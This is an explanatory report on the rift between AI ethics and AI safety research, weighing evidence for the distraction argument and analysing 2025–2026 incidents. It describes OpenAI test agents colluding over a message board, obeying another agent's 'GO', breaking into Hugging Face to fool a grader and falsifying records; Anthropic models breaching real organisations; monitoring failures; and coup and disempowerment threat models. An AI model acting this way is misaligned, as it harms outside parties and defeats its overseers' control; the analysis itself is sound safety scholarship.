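Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the largest group "disengagement" and define it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields. But their scoring can't detect refusal, because a paper gets the lowest mark for engagement if it never mentions the other field. 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never do. Papers can leave out another field without rejecting it, as most articles on heart valves leave out skin disease.

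Neither publication study compared ethics and safety with other neighbouring fields. If 95% of robotics papers also had no substantial discussion of language models, for instance, the figure for ethics and safety would be unremarkable.

Specialisation is probably the main reason the two fields rarely mention each other. They need different skills, and someone who traces circuits inside a model has little reason to discuss hiring law. There was real hostility between the fields in 2023, but much of it appeared in open letters and on social media, which neither study covers. Researchers who despise the other field may also just never cite it, so the low number of confrontational papers doesn't prove goodwill.

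Ordinary specialisation can still do damage where the subjects overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for making language models produce less toxic text have biased the models against marginalised groups. A team that measured only how much abuse its filter stopped would not notice this bias, and a team that studied only bias might never test whether an attacker could get past the filter.

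### Attempts to work together

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called for cooperation in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* in 2019, before the quarrel of 2023. Since 2019, according to Bristow and colleagues, people from both communities have joined in specific demands, such as including general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act, restricting non-consensual deepfakes, and protecting independent researchers who test AI systems. People could support these demands without agreeing on the probability of extinction.

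The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI tries to give both communities a place to meet. Roytburg and Miller welcome it but observe that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics into separate tracks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would go further and treat the two as one field. Some AI ethics researchers reject the effort to bring the two together. Bender called one of her 2023 essays *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, and others deny that both sides have something valuable to offer. AI ethics researchers could also reasonably fear that the better-funded side would set the agenda in a merged field.

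It is unclear whether the appeals that followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 drew in many AI ethics researchers. The papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied go up to July 2025, and Roytburg and Miller's data also end that year. Some of the most prominent calls for a slower pace, in September, came from heads of AI companies, whose power Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors wanted regulators to curb. Even if few ethics researchers signed, that would be weak evidence that they disagreed with the appeals, because in 2023 Bender, Gebru and their co-authors supported several of the pause letter's recommendations and still condemned the letter.

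## Does concern about one take attention from the other?

Much of the 2023 dispute was about whether warnings of extinction made it harder to help people whom AI was already harming. Many AI ethics researchers thought they did. This is the distraction argument, the claim that attention to existential risk draws attention, money or regulation away from present harms. *Nature* made the argument in an editorial that year: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial.

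The argument that concern about extinction takes attention from present harms doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. Parliaments have limited time for new laws, and foundations have limited money. Extinction sounds bigger than a wrongly refused benefit, and the families who lose benefits have few lobbyists. AI companies may also gain, because a product that sounds powerful enough to end the world attracts investors, and rules about future systems don't affect this year's sales. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a preprint, adds that people may accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of avoiding an apocalypse.

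The argument combines four claims, which need different evidence.

| Subject | Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | People who hear about extinction care less about present harms | Experiments on readers; counts of news stories |
| Research money | Work on existential risk uses money that would have gone to present harms | Budgets over time; what the donors would otherwise have funded |
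| Regulation | Lawmakers act on future catastrophes instead of present harms | Laws passed, dropped or delayed, and the reasons |
| Corporate responsibility | Companies escape blame for what their products do now | Company statements; whom people hold responsible |

Swoboda and colleagues examined the argument premise by premise and judged it largely unsupported. However, they relied a good deal on a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum analysis whose author admitted to being closer to AI safety than to AI ethics.

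### Do warnings about extinction make readers care less about present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on public attention. Hoes and Gilardi, both political scientists, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across topics.

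Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how significant their impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

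| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of existential headlines, first test | Effect in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, but only the +0.18 is clearly different from zero after allowing for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of those would appear statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

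The fall of 0.42 points fits the distraction argument, but it narrowly missed significance after the same correction (adjusted P = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not repeat it. The June result has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so it is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42, but a fall of 0.1 could easily have gone undetected. Hoes and Gilardi's title is therefore a little too strong, and they repeat its claim without qualification in their introduction. In their results section, they say only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. The University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, doesn't mention the mixed results.

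The experiments also leave out most of the ways distraction might happen. Participants read five headlines once and could rate every harm as highly as they liked. They were compared with a control group that read nothing, whereas an editor with one space left on the front page has to choose between two stories. Participants also didn't have to divide a budget or schedule bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the results count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

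### What do newspapers write about?

News coverage shows little sign that existential risk has crowded out other subjects. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles about negative effects of AI, from 27 countries and published between January 2022 and October 2024. One article could count under several headings.

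| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job loss and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying on AI too much | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one on a present harm, only about one article in 14 would have been affected. But the count gives a front-page story and a short item equal weight. In a check against human coders, the model also put about 15% of the items in a category that plainly didn't fit. And the period ends before the incidents of 2026, which probably led to many more stories about AI agents acting against instructions.

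The amount of coverage isn't fixed either. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, reporting became more cautious and even alarmist, and grew so much that almost any AI topic must have got more space than before. The 2023 forum analysis found that Google searches for most present harms, and for the people who campaign against them, held steady or rose after that spring's warnings about extinction. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT made people curious about AI in general, and searches for "algorithmic bias" might have risen even more without the warnings.

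Existential risk may also just be a poor way to capture attention, since messages about it scored lowest in Trippenbach and colleagues' test.

### Who pays for what?

Funding figures seem to give the distraction argument more support. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, roughly guesses from public information that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, gave about $400 million to the field in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announces that ten foundations have pledged $500 million over five years for work on AI in areas such as labour, education and democracy. That averages $100 million a year, a quarter of what Coefficient Giving alone is thought to have given to AI safety in 2025.

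This shows that AI safety has richer donors, but not that their money would otherwise have gone to work on social harms. Coefficient Giving gets most of its funds from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. If the couple had never heard of existential risk from AI, they might have spent more on global health and still nothing on biased software. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of its 2025 money to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, but it exists to support humanity's long-term survival, so that money might not have gone to social harms either.

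Some funding for present harms has grown as well. According to the forum analysis, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). This is only one recipient, though. Foundations also often plan grants many months ahead, so the second grant may not reflect that spring's warnings.

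Coefficient Giving thinks total funding for AI safety is still too low, though it is appealing for more donors and so has an interest in that conclusion. Whether the field gets too much depends mostly on how likely loss of control is. If loss of control is practically impossible, the money is wasted even if none of it would otherwise have gone to present harms.

One concern could more plausibly displace the other inside companies, where the same managers decide what researchers work on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and their attention to bias declined. Only 4% of their papers on generative AI, and 6% of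 the universities', dealt with risks such as persuasion, misinformation and errors in medical or financial uses.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology that treats the model itself as the source of danger. They tested neither explanation, and commercial incentives alone could account for much of the pattern. Alignment research makes a chatbot more useful to customers, while a published study of bias in a company's own product could be used against it in a lawsuit. The universities' 6% also suggests a more ordinary cause, which is that the companies keep most of the data on how people use their systems.

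*Brainrot* (2026), a paper about people losing skills and becoming addicted to AI, proposes other reasons, also untested, why companies and academics neglect some harms. It suggests that companies prioritize harms covered by existing law, such as discrimination and hate speech, and that researchers prefer threats that are easy to identify. If so, addiction is neglected partly because attention goes to other present harms.

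Some of the neglected research would help with both worries. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on behavioural risks using keywords that included both "reward-hacking" and "addictive", and found only six from the companies.

### Do lawmakers act on catastrophes instead of present harms?

Governments did become interested in existential risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions Britain's 2023 summit on the subject and SB 1047, a California bill aimed largely at preventing catastrophes. It argues that such strong interest needs an equally strong argument, and that one of the two main arguments is weak. But California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he objected that it could burden AI companies and overlooked the risks of smaller models, and he signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content.

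Swoboda and colleagues also point to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job displacement along with dangers from advanced models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, ending both kinds of provision. The British summit fits the distraction argument better, since it concentrated on extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming and not local air pollution. This reply is only partly convincing, because biased software also crosses borders.

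More recent laws give little sign of a trade-off. In September 2025, Newsom signed a law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control. Two weeks later, he signed another that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. A May 2025 federal law made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images.

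The European Union is a harder case because it delayed its rules for high-risk uses but not those for general-purpose models, which is the pattern critics feared. However, the European Commission justified the delay by citing unfinished technical standards and the cost to business, neither of which is related to extinction.

Lists of laws are crude evidence because they omit bills that lobbyists stopped before a vote and can't show what a legislature would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Some politicians have resisted the subject outright. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The article argues that both sides of the debate pay too little attention to poorer countries, and mentions misinformation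 in Kenya that predates today's chatbots.

### Do companies escape blame?

Timnit Gebru has questioned the credibility of people who invest heavily in AI and then warn that it may destroy humanity. Swoboda and colleagues answer that companies often discuss present harms when their reputation is at stake. In 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called his company's historically inaccurate AI images "unacceptable". They add that frightening legislators would be a risky way to avoid regulation. These replies have some force, but a company can apologize for one embarrassing product and still generally talk about the future.

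Companies can use the distraction argument too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. That position could also benefit a company that wants to release more capable models.

The clearest sign of shifted responsibility concerns malicious use rather than rogue AI. Strauss and colleagues say that AI companies' risk disclosures cover almost exclusively malicious use and leave out profitable uses that may do equal harm. This moves the blame to criminals. In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, describing AI as if it could think made little or no difference to whom members of the public blamed.

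Research funding could matter more than companies' public statements. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender complained in Scientific American that too many AI publications come from corporate labs or from academics with a lot of industry funding. The *AI safety funder bulletin* expects the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, to provide about $250 million for AI safety and related work in 2026. Researchers who depend on such money could find it harder to criticise the company, whichever harm they study.

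### Could present harms distract from loss of control?

Some people in AI safety have the opposite worry. In an exchange reproduced in *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that "ethical" discussion would be an easy distraction from the technical questions that a good outcome depends on. He said that for someone who builds bridges, ethics means making sure the bridge doesn't fall down and kill people. Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint, which they call the scoping argument, that AI ethics recommendations are hard to put into practice.

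When time is short, people have to choose between working on social harms and working on loss of control. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and abuse from training data, which may help with present harms but do nothing against a system that seeks power. An engineer who spends a month on that can't spend the same month on shutdown tests. A company might also fix the faults its customers notice and wrongly conclude that its models are under control.

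But the evidence for this reverse claim is no better than the evidence for the original one. Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis in only one direction. The available counts of funding and published company research don't suggest that work on bias is depriving work on control of resources. The worry is more credible in politics. Some safety advocates say that arguments about bias made the word "safety" so unpopular with the Trump administration that officials stopped listening before anyone could explain loss of control.

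### Can the two concerns help each other?

Suppose 30 of 100 legislators will vote for an AI bill only if it addresses present harms, and 25 only if it addresses loss of control. Neither group can pass its own bill, but a law requiring outside audits and reports of serious incidents might satisfy both and get 55 votes. That law would fail if five of the 55 voted against it because they disliked the other camp.

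*We are fighting a shared battle*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the same few AI companies are the source of both dangers, and that only a coalition of people worried about either one would have the power to restrain them. Roytburg and Miller point out that the technical work overlaps too, since AI ethics researchers who want transparent systems and AI safety researchers who study models' internal workings are both trying to find out why a model does what it does. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers access to records of how their systems behave in use. These records could reveal a biased hiring tool as well as an agent that ignores its limits.

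*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued from history that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. When Hoes and Gilardi's study appeared, Arvind Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to work together. He had no obvious motive to concede the point, since he still considers catastrophic misalignment speculative.

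An alliance is harder where the remedies conflict. If a company lets anyone download a model, independent researchers can examine it for bias, but nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. People who worry about corporate power may welcome a release that people who worry about loss of control may want to forbid.

Some critics also fear that an alliance would limit what they can ask for. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* compares "safe AI" with police reform. When reformers could no longer challenge the system of punishment itself, they could only ask for fair searches and arrests. Campaigners against AI might similarly end up checking audits, unable to object to how companies take people's data and labour. Surveys and counts of news stories would not detect this, because it could happen even while public concern about present harms was rising.

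## Can real cases be sorted into one kind or the other?

The hospital's theft, slip, sale and shortcut are invented cases, so each could be given one main cause. The real incidents of 2025 and 2026 are harder to sort. For each, one can ask who wanted the outcome, whether the system disobeyed, what human carelessness contributed, and whether anyone regained control. The answers clearly indicate malicious use in one well-known case, but most of the others involve both careless people and agents that went beyond their task.

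### Spies who directed their agents

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

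The AI agents pursued the outcome the spies wanted. They also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that didn't work, but these only hindered the spies. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, closed the accounts and warned the victims. Some security researchers complained that the company had published too little for anyone else to check, so Anthropic is the only source for the percentages.

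The spies' campaign was malicious use, even though AI did most of the work. An agent can carry out nearly every step of an operation and still serve someone else's aims. The campaign also broke Anthropic's rules for customers, so Anthropic could call the model disobedient even though it obeyed the spies.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to see how capable they were.

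Nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack another company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of what the agents did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's grading program worked so that they could fool it.

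Many of them already had the answers the marking program checked for, but they believed it would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents did disobey their instructions, which told them to attack a particular piece of software through a particular weakness and said that any other method would fail. Many recognised, in the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, that Hugging Face was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical. We won't." But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

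Some of the agents were also following orders from other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated because its task did not cover real companies. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as permission. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents on some tasks, and it believes they carried the habit over to tasks where it had not allowed cooperation.

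### What OpenAI's staff could have done

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents taking ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a shared service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. At that point, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not understand that agents had been communicating.

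OpenAI also had a monitoring system that it did not use on these tests. When it later ran the system on records of the incident, it found that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is OpenAI's own assessment, and by then it had improved the monitors knowing what to look for, so the system might have done worse at the time.

Human choices had also shaped the agents' behaviour. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, reports that OpenAI had trained the model that did most of the hacking to be more persistent than many others. During a training run that contributed to this model, complicated forms of cheating became more frequent, and the training reinforced them.

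OpenAI then asked its persistent model to work on tasks that it could not solve. The company's models had never produced a correct answer to any of 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. METR reports that many of the tasks are impossible to solve as instructed, which the test's designers had not intended.

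### Was it loss of control?

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Agents then gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research computers. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests, and the next day OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in. The alert came 11 days after the agents in these tests reached the internet, and 54 days after OpenAI's agents first did so without permission.

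This was a control failure but not loss of control in the sense used here, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it tried. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Fortune (2026) that the hack should be a "wake-up call to take loss of control seriously". Hobbhahn's comment is compatible with that classification, because the ability to stop an agent is of little use while nobody notices what it is doing.

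METR's account has limits that matter for this judgement. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident, so most of the evidence of carelessness comes from the company itself. There were too many records for the investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise them. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the records, although the cases METR found were small tests.

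### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

Nobody had wanted this either, but the agents' part in it was different, because they attacked computers at people's request. Their tests were simulated hacking exercises, and a "configuration error" had connected them to the open internet, as bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* adds that all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation,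 so they took real organisations for part of the exercise.

That resembles the hospital assistant's slip more than the agent's shortcut. The models went beyond what their testers intended, but perhaps not beyond their instructions as they understood them. A careful person would still have checked whether the target was real, and a company could reasonably want its agents to do the same. In Lynch and colleagues' blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it said it was in a test. Anthropic's breaches suggest an opposite danger, that an agent that mistakes the real world for an exercise will do damage it might otherwise avoid.

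The earliest breach happened in April, so Anthropic took about three months to find it. Anthropic had run these tests without the monitoring it usually applies to models on general release. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of internet access. On 27 July, it told the affected organisations and Irregular, its partner in the tests.

| | Who wanted the outcome? | Did the agents disobey? | What did people do carelessly? | Did anyone regain control? |
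|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign (2025) | The spies | They obeyed the spies but broke Anthropic's rules | Not a main cause, as far as anyone outside knows | The spies never lost it; Anthropic closed their accounts |
| Hugging Face (July 2026) | Nobody at OpenAI | Yes, and many wrote that the attack was outside their task | Ignored or misread warnings, left monitoring off, set unsolvable tasks | Yes, but only after OpenAI's alert on 19 July |
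| Anthropic's breaches (April to July 2026) | Nobody at Anthropic | Arguably; they took real targets for simulated ones | Connected the tests to the internet and took months to notice | Yes, Anthropic stopped the tests |

### How common are such cases?

MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that by 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about harmful or unexpected activity by its models. Some belonged to governments and universities, partly because OpenAI often gives its models research tasks that send them to official sources. In some cases, models had got past access controls or used login details left exposed online. In others, they had cluttered public pages with messages to one another, which is more a nuisance than a break-in.

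OpenAI considered the Hugging Face break-in the most severe of these incidents. Its list covers only what a review of one company's records had found so far, so it doesn't measure how often agents exceed their limits. Companies also have less reason to reveal incidents that harm nobody outside the company. A safety researcher quoted by CNAS (2026) thinks the public may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg."

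### Misconfiguration or rogue AI?

The same incident can sound like a machine's crime or an engineer's mistake, depending on who is named as the cause. Nolan (2026) wrote that Anthropic's models "broke out" of their testing environment, although a human error had given them the connection. An entry on these breaches in the OECD's database of AI incidents, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), instead attributes them to a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. (The entry is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view.)

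Critics of describing an AI as rogue think it excuses companies. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said of the Hugging Face break-in, "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," according to WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that calling an AI rogue moves the blame from the company to the model. He also thought companies benefit when their products sound like science fiction.

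Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute took the other side in a post quoted by Common Dreams. He concluded that "the AI itself was the attacker" because no malevolent person was using it.

Cools and Wildeford are each partly right. OpenAI's staff decided which safeguards to use, and they missed the warnings. But Cools also said the system had followed specific instructions, which METR's later findings contradict. The agents had instructions to hack, which made an attack on somebody more likely, but those instructions ruled out the methods they used.

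Both explanations can be true. The break-in would probably not have happened if either OpenAI had acted on the warnings or its agents had given up on impossible tasks. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the model was dangerous and also accuses OpenAI of "a total lack of oversight."

An agent's independence also doesn't excuse its developer. Someone who keeps a dangerous dog behind a broken fence is responsible if it bites a neighbour, even if nobody told it to bite. Both companies accepted some responsibility. OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which leaves open how much of the fault was Irregular's.

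How people describe an incident does affect what they fix. A company that sees only a misconfiguration will correct its settings but may leave the model just as likely to cheat, while one that sees only a rogue model may retrain it but still give staff no clear rule for stopping a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem and only later as misalignment. The company is now addressing both by isolating its tests more strictly and training models to stop when a task is impossible. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

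OpenAI also found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the usual safeguards of ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. A 100-fold drop would reduce 700 agents to seven, which may be too few to organise anything similar. But a single agent found the Hugging Face login details that the others used, so even a very low rate isn't safe when a company runs tens of thousands of agents.

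### Could many small harms add up to a catastrophe?

In all these cases, investigators could identify a day when something went wrong. Some researchers think social harms and loss of control could merge more slowly, without any such day.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, AI causes many smaller disruptions that weaken a society's ability to recover, until an event the society could once have survived leads to irreversible collapse.

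Suppose a country can cope with 10 units of disruption at a time. Unemployment, forged news, cybercrime and distrust of the police each take up 2, leaving room for 2 more. A power cut that adds 3 is then too much, though the country could have coped with it without the other problems. Kasirzadeh adds that the problems can make one another worse. For example, forged news increases distrust, and distrust makes it harder for a government to correct forged news.

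Kasirzadeh's main scenario is set in 2040. After years of manipulation, surveillance and job losses, an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people stop believing official announcements, and regional conflicts grow into wars. No superintelligence is involved. Kasirzadeh concludes that it is unsound to treat social and existential risks as separate. She wants regulators in different sectors to share signs of trouble, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

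The main objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its prospects for good. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks can spread, but the world also recovered from it, partly because scientists and manufacturers in different countries could work together. Her argument better supports a warning about severe global damage than one about permanent collapse. It is also hard to test, because a quiet decade could mean either that society is resilient or that the pressure is still building.

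### Could people lose control without anyone taking it?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Krueger (a co-author of ARCHES) and others begin by observing that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, institutions could neglect people with much less harm to themselves.

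A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to listen to strikers, because a general strike would threaten most of its income. If companies run by AI later provide 80% and taxes on wages only 20%, a strike would threaten much less. Those companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and the media, which would make it harder for voters to reverse the change. All of this could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner. The outcome is close to the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe, and it begins with automation, an ordinary social harm.

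Obedient AI could, however, help people defend their interests. Voters could use it to monitor officials, and could tax the companies or own shares in them. Pensioners already keep political power without working, but they live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves, so their example is less reassuring for a society where hardly anyone works. Much would depend on whether voters secured these protections while governments still needed them.

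Competition may explain why people would hand over decisions they would rather keep. Suppose two shipping companies can each either have staff review an AI system's decisions or let the system act alone. The table gives each company's profit in millions.

| | Company B keeps the reviews | Company B drops the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A keeps the reviews** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 12 |
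| **Company A drops the reviews** | A earns 12, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

Company A earns more by dropping the reviews whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore drop them and earn 8 each, although they could have earned 10 each by keeping them. A fine of 3 for dropping the reviews would change this. A would then earn 9 by dropping its reviews and 10 by keeping them if B kept its own, or 5 by dropping them and 6 by keeping them if B didn't.

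Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. If unreviewed decisions led to accidents that took 3 from the company's own profits, the accidents would have the same effect as the fine. But this protection fails when somebody else bears the losses, as Hugging Face did for part of OpenAI's accident. It also fails if the mistakes are too rare, or their effects too slow, to appear in the company's accounts. Between states, there may be nobody to impose a fine, and a general who fears a faster enemy has little time to review decisions.

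### Could a few people seize power with obedient AI?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a quicker route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to seize power illegally have always needed many helpers, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. Leaders who could replace soldiers and officials with AI would no longer need their consent.

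Davidson and his co-authors identify three dangers. The head of a state or company could deploy AI loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people trust. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup or develop weapons.

The main objection is that a coup's opponents would also have AI. Courts, parliaments and rival companies could use it to detect a plot, and armed forces have good reasons not to buy weapons that obey one person. This objection is persuasive as long as several groups have systems of similar ability. It is less persuasive if one developer gets far ahead, or if an army replaces its soldiers with AI before anyone has checked whom the new systems obey.

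Secret loyalty makes it especially hard to say which of the two worries has come true. If an army's AI secretly obeyed a plotter, the generals would see a system that ignored their orders and that they could not stop, while the plotter would see one that worked perfectly. Inspectors would need much the same methods to find such a loyalty beforehand as researchers are developing to find misaligned goals, because in both cases the system behaves well until it has an opportunity to act on its hidden aim.
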